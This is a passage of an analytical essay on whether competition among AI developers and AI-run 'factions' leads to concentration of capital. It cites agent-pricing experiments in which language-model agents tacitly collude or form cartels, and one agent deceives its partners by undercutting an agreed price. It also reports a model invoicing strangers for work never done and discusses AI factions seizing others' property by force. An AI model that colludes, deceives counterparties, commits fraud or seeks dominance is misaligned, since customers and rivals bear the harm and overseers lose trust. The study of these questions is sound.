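Followers are further behind in some skills. In cybersecurity, the best open model reached a level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, so even this wider gap seems to have been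 closing.

The overall lag has stayed at roughly two to six months, and the lag in cybersecurity shows no sign of growing. A strong intelligence feedback loop should have made these lags grow. The gap equation for technological diffusion predicts this stability when followers keep learning from the leader, although the same lag would matter more if progress sped up.

These comparisons cover only public models, and the leaders have better unreleased ones. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed results for three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above Claude Fable 5.2. The leader's advantage may therefore be some months longer than Raschka's figure. It may also matter more, because the company can use unreleased models for research, and outsiders can't copy their answers.

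The lead among closed models has changed hands, which is also evidence against a strong feedback loop. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason at length. Anthropic sped up similarly only in late 2025, but then overtook OpenAI. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same advance at different times. If so, a head start of about a year on a major new method did not give OpenAI a permanent lead.

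### Whether size or skill sets the leader apart

Korinek and Vipra warned that rising computing costs were reducing the number of developers a market of a given size could support. If the computation used to train a leading model grew 4.1 times a year, it would have increased about 70-fold between 2023 and 2026. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by common estimates, so a leading model of 2026 should have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁷.

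By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best of their time. He also says better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than extra computing has. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan says only "most".

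Many companies can easily afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. This supports Goldstein and Salib's argument, because the price of the final training run keeps out few serious competitors.

But it could also make a lead harder to copy, because a rival with enough money can buy chips more easily than a method that another company keeps secret. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. Kaplan adds that computing may still be the most important resource for research, so a company that could afford one good training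 run might not be able to afford the thousands of experiments that lead to it.

So far, individual AI models have lost their value quickly, but being ahead has remained valuable. On one popular platform in early 2025, a model stayed among the five most used for an average of just over six weeks (tmychow). Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, argues that this need not hurt the developer. If followers take three months to catch up and the leader releases something better every three months, the leader always has the best model to sell. But it has to keep releasing better models to stay ahead, and OpenAI and Google have both lost ground quickly.

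Investors have bet heavily on Anthropic, the current leader. Goldstein and Salib cite a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. After its first day on the stock market, on 19 November, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week the shares had fallen below their offer price, and by 4 December, Fortune reports, they were about 45 per cent above it. A valuation is a forecast of profits, and forecasts in this industry have proved unreliable. In October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, far above every other independent developer.

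### A century of growing concentration

The AI industry is too young to show what happens over decades. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), by Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, uses tax statistics to study American corporations over a much longer period. The largest 1 per cent of corporations held about 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 per cent in the 2010s. The share held by the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent.

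Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and those industries also tended to increase their output faster. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann conclude that economies of scale have grown stronger. This pattern fits Sutton's account of firms that compete by spending on quality, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies grew mainly by limiting production to raise prices.

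This concentration is still far from a single owner. The United States has around six million corporations, so the largest 0.1 per cent are about 6,000 separate companies. They grew under antitrust laws, which may have kept the number from falling further.

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues argue that new technology and easier price comparison have helped the most productive firms, because customers now switch more readily to whichever seller is slightly better. Between 1982 and 2012 the four largest firms' share of sales rose from 38 to 43 per cent in the average American manufacturing industry, and from 24 to 35 per cent in finance. Workers' share of income fell mainly because sales moved to these "superstar" firms, which spend relatively little of their revenue on wages.

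Concentration in manufacturing rose by five percentage points over thirty years. Concentration in AI has changed much faster, with Anthropic's share of spending on model access rising by 15 points in one year, but trends in a young market can also reverse much faster.

### From one industry to all capital

Even someone who controlled the entire AI industry today would hold very little of the world's capital. Davidson estimates the world's productive capital at $400 trillion. Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion is 0.4 per cent of that, and it is divided among many shareholders. Businesses spend $177 billion a year on AI, which is about 0.16 per cent of world output.

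How quickly a monopolist could turn its profits into ownership of everything else depends on its sales and its profit margin. Suppose it starts with almost no capital and reinvests all its monopoly profits, while its other investments grow exactly as fast as everyone else's. If the world's capital is four times annual output, the time until it owns half is

4 × ln 2 / (sales as a fraction of world output × profit margin)

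| Sales as part of world output | Profit margin | Years until it owns half of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 50% | about 3,500 |
| 6% | 1% | about 4,600 |
| 6% | 50% | about 92 |
| 50% | 50% | about 11 |

The second row resembles a scenario in Goldstein and Salib's essay, but theirs has four competing companies instead of one. In their 2045, AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of a world economy worth $672 trillion. Each company takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds its profit to 1 per cent, or $100 billion. Such companies would be enormous by today's standards but would never come close to owning the economy. Goldstein and Salib add that another company in the supply chain, such as a chip maker without competitors, might collect the profits instead.

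The last row is closer to what Korinek and Vipra say about AI that can perform any mental task a person can. They write that the market for AI models "would be the entire economy" and that dominating it would bring unprecedented power. This would require AI to take over a large part of all production and one developer to keep high margins throughout. The calculation also assumes that governments do not tax the profits, shareholders do not spend them, and customers do not find another supplier. If any of these assumptions failed, the time would be longer.

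A developer can also move into its customers' industries, much as the conglomerate in the LessWrong essay uses one protected market to enter the next. Programming tools are the clearest example so far. Menlo Ventures estimates that annual sales of the AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while sales of all other companies' AI coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The developers' share of the market therefore rose from about 22 to 71 per cent, even though many of their competitors were also their customers.

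AI developers have had much less success outside coding. Established software companies have been gaining share in AI tools for human resources, data science and the management of computer systems, and they have 91 per cent of sales in the last category. Coding is the work that AI developers know best, and a computer can quickly check much of the result. A developer that wanted to run hospitals or copper mines would need knowledge, equipment and licences that a better model does not supply.

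## What AI agents do when they compete in experimental markets

Researchers have begun to put AI agents in charge of small, mostly simulated businesses, which provides some direct evidence of how the agents treat their rivals. One seller might drive the others out, all of them might survive and keep competing, or they might collude, in which case each keeps its own capital but they stop competing.

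### Why collusion is tempting and fragile

*Tacit collusion* means that rivals keep prices high or divide a market without an explicit agreement. The simulated market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows what sellers can gain and lose. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Each period, they set their prices simultaneously, and customers tend to prefer the cheaper products.

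| | Price | Profit per firm in each period |
|---|---|---|
| All four compete | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| All four charge what a monopolist would | 2.05 | 0.20 |
| One undercuts the other three | 1.50 against 2.05 | 0.34 for the undercutter, 0.08 for the others |

Collusion multiplies the profit of each of the four firms by about 2.5. Because they all gain equally, the Herfindahl index of market concentration stays at 0.25, even though customers pay a monopoly price. Capital moves from buyers to sellers, but not from one seller to another.

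Any firm that undercuts the collusive price earns an extra 0.14 per period until its rivals respond. If they respond by returning to the competitive price, it earns 0.12 less per period than it did under collusion. Two periods of competitive prices wipe out the gain if rivals respond after one period, but it takes about 12 if they respond after ten, because the undercutter has gained 1.4 by then.

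Collusion lasts only while rivals notice price cuts quickly and punish them for long enough. AI agents could check one another's public prices every second, which ought to help them collude. Discounts that a seller negotiates privately with each customer are much harder to see. The firms must also expect to keep competing, because nobody can punish a price cut made in the last period.

### Agents that avoid price wars

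In the best-known experiment, from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

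Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second stated that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets, but the first led to higher prices and to combined profits close to a monopolist's. A seller could easily choose wording like the first set's without meaning to collude. The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

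The reason may be that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mention a price war, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a warning against price wars, and resumed the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices. When one firm cut its price, the other tended to cut its own for several periods, by less each time. This roughly matches the punishment that sustains collusion in theory.

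Neither firm in this market could go bankrupt, expand or buy the other, so the experiment can't show whether competition would eliminate one of them. It tested only whether two permanent rivals would compete hard, and they mostly did not.

Real sellers have had similar results with simpler software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that in markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

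### Rivals that run on different models

Two copies of GPT-4 might collude because they make decisions in similar ways. Lee tested this by giving the four firms small, cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in 11 combinations, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods.

When all four firms ran on the same model, their profits varied widely depending on the model. Claude firms captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini firms 72 per cent and DeepSeek firms 24 per cent. GPT firms captured none of it, because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. Markets that mixed models were on average about as collusive as single-model markets, although two GPT firms among the four were enough to keep prices from settling.

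Some colluders in mixed markets gained more than others. Gemini opened with the highest prices and the others settled a few cents below it, so they benefited from its high price and also took some of its customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five.

Under Lee's demand formula, a firm that charges 2.00 while the other three charge 2.05 earns about 16 per cent more than each of them. The firms in the experiment could not invest their profits. If they could have, the firm with the lower price would have grown faster than its partners for as long as they tolerated its lower price, so collusion between unequal partners can also slowly concentrate capital. The models Lee used were the weakest each AI company offered and did almost no reasoning before they answered. A better model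 in Gemini's place might have punished the others more often.

### Dividing the market

Rivals can also collude by dividing up markets. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*), two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 each decided how much to make of two products. Each firm could make one of the products at a lower cost than its rival could. Without communicating, each withdrew from the other product.

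Some of this is ordinary specialisation, which lowers costs. But it also leaves customers with one main seller for each product. In the Cournot example used earlier for mergers, two firms earn 2/9 each if they compete in two equal markets and 1/4 each if they take one market apiece. Factions that divided the economy like this could all keep their capital for a long time, provided each believed that if it entered a neighbour's market, the neighbour would enter its own.

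*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, using 90 runs for each set of rules. According to Lee's summary, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but instructions prohibiting it did not.

### Vending machines on the same street

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, gives agents more freedom. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email and set prices. It goes bankrupt if it fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. In the competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and work together, but Andon Labs scores each agent only on its own money.

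*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, a 2026 report by Andon Labs, gives the latest Arena results, which come from four games between three models. The table compares these results with six runs in which each model had no competitors.

| | Final balance alone | Final balance in the Arena | Share of the three Arena balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 40% |
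| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 30% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but on average the other two finished with more than 15 times their starting money. Competition seems to have narrowed the gap between GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 from 56 per cent to 30 per cent, though four games are too few to be sure. The rules also protect the losers by limiting each agent to one machine, so the leader can't use its profits to open a second one or buy out a competitor.

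None of these three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Its predecessor, Opus 5, proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, also formed a cartel, according to Futurism. The rules gave all of these models similar reasons to collude, so the change probably came from their training, although their opponents changed as well. It is therefore hard to predict from today's experiments whether future factions would collude.

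An explicit agreement can collapse within a day. In a game reported in July 2026, three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15. Sol then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), which reduced its profit on each bottle by 1.5 per cent. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to a Ukrainian report on the same game, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it, but management never intervened.

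GPT-4's unspoken collusion in the earlier experiment was far more durable than this explicit cartel. One reason may be that the products in that experiment differed somewhat from each other, so a tiny price cut won few extra customers. Bottles of water are all alike, so a one-cent cut could take nearly every sale. The vending agents also know that the game ends after a year, which leaves less time to punish an agent that undercuts the others.

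### Businesses with real money

Agents that make thousands of dollars in a simulation have so far made nothing in real markets. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each designed and started five businesses, such as a translation service and a seller of funeral programmes. Each business had $1,000 and could not contact strangers to find customers (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

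All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's lost the least, an average of $89, but made no sales. Claude's made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. Few human founders would be profitable after 77 hours either, so the test is weak evidence of what these agents could do in a year.

An earlier test with looser rules had a worse result. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. They earned no revenue in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Another model was idle for over 40 hours. The agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent another $360. Until agents can reliably earn more than they cost to run, only simulations can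 show how they would divide the profits.

### When the customers are agents too

AI agents may also do much of the buying, and their habits could determine which sellers grow. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market where customers' agents chose among offers from businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. These agents tended to accept the first proposal they received.

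Buyers' habit of taking the first acceptable offer could turn an ordinary market into a winner-take-all one. A seller that replies in one second would beat one that replies in two, even if the slower one is cheaper, so a faction with faster computers might win most of the sales. But whoever runs the marketplace could remove the advantage by collecting all the offers before showing them to buyers, or could sell the first place in the queue. This control over the order of offers might give the operator more power than any seller.

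In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shop there. They randomly varied things such as prices, ratings and each product's position on the page. Purchases concentrated on a few products, but the three models gave the same products very different market shares.

How concentrated such a market becomes depends on how many models the buyers use. Suppose each model makes 70 per cent of its purchases from a different favourite seller. If every buyer uses the same model, one seller gets 70 per cent of the market. If buyers are split evenly among three models, each favourite gets about 23 per cent of the market from its own model's users and perhaps a little from the others. A seller could also lose its lead as soon as buyers switched to a new model that favours a different seller. The company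 that trains the dominant shopping model would have a more secure position than the leading seller.

### Wealth among many agents

Most economic experiments with AI agents are too small to show whether capital concentrates. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that many have only two agents and a fixed way of interacting. A few experiments from 2026 follow larger groups.

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 retailers, each run by a different model and starting with 22,500 units of money. In every round, the retailers bid for a limited supply of goods, then set prices and wrote slogans to attract customers. It is one of the few experiments in which money can compound, because retailers could not bid more than they owned and those that made a profit could buy more stock in the next round.

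Across ten runs, the four most successful retailers earned an average of 73 per cent of all profits. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 36,589, which raised its share of the retailers' combined capital from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. During a typical run, inequality increased and the number of active retailers fell, but the Herfindahl index stayed within the range that economists consider competitive.

Much of this inequality came from differences in ability. One model never submitted a valid bid, so its own errors shut it out of the market in every run. Factions with equally good AI would have fewer such failures. The runs lasted only six rounds, and the biggest changes came at the start, so they can't show whether the leaders' advantage would have kept growing.

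In a longer simulation, *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a model of a Nepalese lakeside town, where they earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. Agents who began a two-week period richer than others mostly ended it richer too, with a correlation of 0.964 between starting and ending wealth.

When Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 AI agents in a simulated town, the agents still held 96.7 per cent of the money 311 time steps later. They had neither spent it nor invested it. The result resembles the constant shares that equal returns would produce, but it came from the agents' passivity. Replacing the underlying model changed every outcome the researchers measured, so agents running on another model might have been less passive.

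Agents in such simulations also cannot build up a lasting technical lead. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that they reason with the abilities they start with and acquire no new skills or tools that persist. The simulations therefore leave out most of the ways a real faction might pull ahead, such as spending its profits on research or on training a better model.

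The most extreme example of concentration comes from a live online economy of AI agents. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the top four participants had 97.2 per cent of the total on 19 October 2026. The operators then changed the rules, including by adding a progressive tax on agents that create new entries. By 25 October the top four had between 49 and 57 per cent, depending on the counting method.

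The top ten still had 92 to 93 per cent after the change, so most of what the leaders lost probably went to the participants just below them. The tax also didn't stop agents from earning in proportion to their size when others built on their earlier entries. The operators changed several rules at once, so the tax's effect can't be separated from that of the other changes. But they roughly halved the leaders' share in six days, and no competitor in any of these experiments did anything comparable.

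## Coalitions, law and force as limits on a leader

The operators of the online agent economy could halve the leaders' share because they wrote its rules. An economy of AI factions may have nobody who can write its rules, in which case the weaker factions would have to restrain a leader themselves.

### Why rivals may unite against a leader

In his January 2026 argument for an oligopoly of AIs, Beren Millidge accepts much of the case for expecting a single conglomerate. Like Wei Dai, he thinks AI systems will keep gaining from size for longer than human organisations do, so an early lead should grow. He compares this with strategy games such as *Civilization*, where a larger empire has more land, people and science and so expands faster. Against computer-controlled opponents, a player who gets well ahead is almost certain to win.

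In games among several people, the others usually see that the leader is on course to win and combine against them. Millidge says the alliances shift for many rounds and then tend to settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength. He expects AI factions to behave similarly. He thinks a few AIs of unequal power are more likely than a singleton, because the leader could beat any one rival but not several at once.

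In the example of four factions, A has 40 units of capital, well ahead of B's 25, but B, C and D together have 60. If A grows faster than they do, they eventually lose that majority. A draws level when its capital has risen by a factor of 1.5 relative to theirs, which takes about 20 years if its growth rate is 2 percentage points higher and 2 years if it is 20 points higher. If it is 200 points higher, the other three have about eleven weeks to organise. Millidge makes an exception for extremely fast growth for this reason.

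Millidge thinks a singleton depends mainly on how long the leader's head start is compared with the time its AI needs to double its own abilities. With a six-month head start, a doubling time of three months would make the leader's AI four times better before the next faction began, while a doubling time of one week would make it 67 million times better. Millidge leans towards the slower figure because training a new model commonly takes three to six months, chips and power supplies take longer to expand, and research seems to have diminishing returns. He is far from certain, because an AI that learned continuously, as people do, would not have to wait for the next training run.

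The leader also has to turn its better AI into power before its rivals catch up. A cyberattack on their laboratories would probably be the fastest way. A leader with enough money could hire away its rivals' staff or outbid them for all the available computing power, but Millidge thinks earning that much would take longer than the few months a close race allows, especially if customers could buy nearly equal AI elsewhere. Rivals would also have plenty of warning, because they would notice someone buying most of the world's chips. Political influence is slow too, since elections are years apart.

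Millidge admits that games exaggerate how readily coalitions form, because players can talk instantly and care about little except winning. In his reading of history, disunity at home did more than foreign alliances to limit empires until about the seventeenth century. AI factions could communicate at least as well as players do, but they might not all want power. The forest faction might stay neutral in return for a guarantee of its woodland. Every member of an alliance would also rather the others paid for it.

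### Whether the coalition would turn on itself

A coalition strong enough to stop a leader could also take the leader's place. Davidson raises this problem in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world. Among 100 parties with equal shares, 51 could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Repeating this with the smallest possible majority each time would shrink the group to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. The parties can foresee this, so they might prefer that nobody started.

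How much factions fear the precedent depends on how they value capital. Suppose 100 factions each start with 1 per cent of the total, and chance decides who gets left out until two remain with half each. Each faction has a 2 per cent chance of ending with half, so its expected share is still 1 per cent. A faction that values capital linearly would lose only some gains from trade, but a more cautious one would find the gamble terrible.

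Even if all 100 factions are cautious, they might not stay together. Suppose each will help exclude others only if it is sure that it won't be excluded later. Two equal factions are safe from each other because neither has a majority. A group of three is unsafe because two can exclude the third and then be safe. A group of four is safe because any three that excluded the fourth would become an unsafe group of three. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are also safe. So 64 of the 100 factions could exclude the other 36 without fear of being excluded later.

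The result is rather different for the four unequal factions. A and D together have 55 units, enough to outgrow the others, but A would hold 73 per cent of that bloc and could drop D next. B or C would run the same risk by joining A. B, C and D are safer together, because none of them has a majority of their combined 60 units. Two of them could still drop the third, but the larger of the two could then drop the smaller, so the smaller should refuse to take part. On this reasoning the coalition against the leader holds together, as Millidge expects. It requires the small factions to think several moves ahead, however, and it fails if A can commit itself to keeping its ally.

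Davidson gives four reasons why fear of the precedent might not restrain anyone. Factions may take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do. A shared ideology may convince them that no later group will form against them. AI may let them make believable promises never to split. And a government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

He finds ideology and government the most convincing. Among AI factions, a group with closely related models and similar goals might come closest to having a shared ideology, and its members could trust one another and exclude everyone else. A single faction with more than half of all capital would resemble the government, since it would have no allies to worry about as long as its own copies stayed loyal.

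### Competition law, taxes and nationalisation

Law can act much earlier than a coalition that forms only when a leader has become frightening. A competition authority can block a merger or break up a company that owns only a tiny part of the economy. A tax can also slow a leader down. If A's capital grows at 7 per cent a year and everyone else's at 5, a yearly tax of 2 per cent on A's capital alone keeps its share at 40 per cent. Nationalisation is more drastic, but a government that seized A would also acquire its lead.

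In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) sees competition policy as a critical tool, but describes a catastrophic case, which he considers unlikely, where governments abandon it. In this scenario, governments that badly need growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies a separate, more lenient set of laws. This gives the companies an advantage in buying others, and they absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. Because AI matters to national security, the state makes them partners instead of restraining them. They can eventually punish a firm by refusing it service, or cut off a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

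In the past, he notes, governments took control of factories mostly during major wars, as when Ford's plants switched from cars to bombers. AI has military uses in peacetime too, so the partnership might be permanent. Carvalho adds that this path depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the leading companies. If followers stay only a few months behind, governments and customers can turn to them instead.

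A leader can also try to buy influence over the people who write or enforce the law. Suppose the 2 per cent tax on A raises 0.8 units a year, which the government shares among B, C and D in proportion to their capital. Each year A lobbies for repeal, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the money spent on lobbying. If B, C and D act together, both sides have 0.8 at stake, spend equal amounts and each win half the time. If B, C and D each act only in their own interest, B has 0.33 at stake, C 0.27 and D 0.20. Only B then gains from spending anything, and A wins 71 per cent of the time. Keeping the tax therefore requires nearly as much unity among the smaller factions as a military alliance would.

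Davidson expects a company that tried to outgrow the world to lobby, fight antitrust cases in court, warn that any disruption would damage the economy, and try to make the government depend on its services. But he also thinks the government would have very strong security reasons to intervene, since so much industry could produce weapons. A government that didn't act until it depended on the company's AI to run its own ministries may have waited too long.

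### Who would enforce property rights

In his reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that property and taxes depend on whoever holds real power. He thinks a worldwide wealth tax could work if the main powers wanted it, because governments already know how to control capital movements and can pressure weaker countries. He doubts that ordinary voters, once the economy and the army no longer needed them, could make the main powers want it.

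Mowshowitz is just as doubtful that today's property claims would survive. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on them to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. If AIs can own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with nearly all of it. They might also agree to take what people still own while respecting each other's claims. He says groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often had their property taken.

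If he is right, law among the AI factions could outlast the law that protects people, because strong factions can retaliate. A weak faction would be in much the same position as the people. If A, B and C could defend themselves and D could not, the three might divide D's 15 units and keep honouring contracts with one another. C would have reason to object, because it would then be the smallest. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay argued that extreme inequality itself undermines property rights, because people without a stake in the rules stop upholding them.

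Some writers think owners could protect themselves without any state. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, a survey by Powell and Stringham (2009), describes proposals by Murray Rothbard and David Friedman for competing companies that would sell policing and court services. In Friedman's version, customers' willingness to pay decides which laws prevail, so a leading faction with 40 per cent of all capital could outbid any other for the laws it wanted.

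The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that one protection company would become dominant and then turn into a minimal state. The economist Gordon Tullock expected whoever was best at using force to overpower the others and impose a government, which might still benefit everyone by ending the fighting. Anthony de Jasay objected to the more hopeful theories, arguing that any state serves its own interests first. If Nozick or Tullock is right, a single power could emerge from the business of protection even while many owners still held capital.

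An enforcer also has to be strong, which leaves everyone else worse off. *The Optimal Degree of Centralization* (Zheng, 2016) models a centre that helps whichever region is attacked. The centre can deter aggression only if it takes enough power from the regions, which makes them less productive. Among the four factions, an enforcer would need 25 units to bring D's side up to A's 40. It would then be as large as B, so the factions would have created another rival to watch. If B and C made a firm promise to defend D, the three would have 60 units against A's 40 without creating a new rival.

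### When money gives way to force

If neither courts nor allies protect a faction, others may find it cheaper to seize its capital than to trade for it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer spent much of his career on such conflicts. In a formula that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes from Tullock, a side with force A beats a side with force B with probability

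p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive a difference in force is. The lobbying example used the same formula with m = 1. As m increases, the larger side comes closer to certain victory. If each faction commits all its capital, A's chances are:

| | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40) against B (25) | 62% | 80% | 99% |
| A (40) against B, C and D together (60) | 40% | 23% | 2% |

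Decisive weapons therefore help a leader against one rival but hurt its chances against a united coalition with more capital. With m = 3, if A risked its 40 units by attacking everyone, it would have a 23 per cent chance of holding all 100, an average of 23 units. If A had 60 units, the average would be 77. For any m above 1, fighting all the others raises a faction's expected capital once it has more than half of the total, provided the war does not destroy too much. At that point, a linear faction that had grown entirely by trade would have a reason to stop trading. A cautious faction with 60 units might still refuse to attack, because it would have a 23 per cent chance of losing everything.

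A leader with well under half of the total can also win if its rivals fail to unite. Suppose m = 3 and the winner of each fight takes everything the loser had, with no damage. A attacks D, then C, then B. Its chances of winning the three fights are 95, 95 and 96 per cent, so it takes everything 87 per cent of the time. If B and C join forces as soon as D has fallen, A has 55 units against their 45 and wins that war 65 per cent of the time. If they had joined D in its defence, A would have won only 23 per cent of the time. The coalition therefore has to protect its smallest member, even if that member contributes little.

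### How an armed peace might last

Factions without a common ruler need not be constantly at war. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) uses "anarchy" for a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Its examples include relations between countries, Chicago's gangs during Prohibition and elephant seals fighting over females. Each participant divides its effort between production and fighting, and the system can be stable.

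Anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns, meaning m is low enough, and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into either a hierarchy or what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, where nobody holds on to anything long enough to defend it, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

The value of m determines whether conflict makes the factions more equal or less. Suppose A and B spend the same fraction of their capital on arms, and each round of conflict divides their combined capital in the ratio given by the formula. A starts with 1.6 times as much as B. With m = 1/2, the ratio falls to 1.26 after one round and 1.12 after two. With m = 3, it rises to 4.1, then 69, then more than 300,000. The dividing line is m = 1, much as p = 1 separated converging from diverging fortunes in von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry's growth formula.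 A balance that had rested on trade and courts could therefore survive the loss of the courts if attack was fairly indecisive, but would otherwise quickly give way to rule by one faction.

If trade stopped being secure, small factions could lose their independence even if nobody attacked, because they need a minimum income to keep running. Suppose D needs 8 of its 15 units to run its computers. If it also had to spend 10 units on arms to stay safe, it could not afford both, and would have to sell itself or accept another faction's protection.

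Hirshleifer's 1989 paper also asks when factions would disarm altogether. Under the formula above they never would, because the smallest force would take everything from an unarmed neighbour. That seems too pessimistic where the loser can hide part of what it has. For such cases he makes the outcome depend on the difference between the two forces, so that an unarmed side keeps something:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

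With k = 0.04, neither side gains by arming as long as the prize is worth no more than 100 units to each. If it is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 units on arms, while the second spends nothing and keeps about 7 per cent of the prize. AI factions might often be able to hide copies of themselves and scatter their data centres, which favours disarmament. But economic growth makes the prize larger, so a peace that held when the economy was small might fail as it grows. A faction that always has a use for more capital, such as the telescope faction, would be more willing to arm than one that wants a fixed amount of woodland.

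Kevin Dowd, another economist, thought Hirshleifer had overlooked peaceful kinds of anarchy. In *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, Dowd (1997) argues that the losses from fighting give people a strong reason to agree on rules and arbitrators. Medieval merchants ran their own courts. One fish seller had to make good a delivery of herring he had mixed with sticklebacks and rotten fish. A trader who ignored a ruling soon found that nobody would deal with him.

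Ostracism works well against a fish seller because he needs the other merchants far more than they need him. It would still hurt a faction with 40 per cent of all capital, since the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it, but it would barely affect a faction with 90 per cent. Dowd's peaceful anarchy could therefore help to preserve a balance between factions, but would be unlikely to restore one once a faction had become that dominant.

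### Why the poor may fight harder

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observes that in open conflict poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because it is rational for them to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. Hirshleifer uses the poorer side's gains to explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor.

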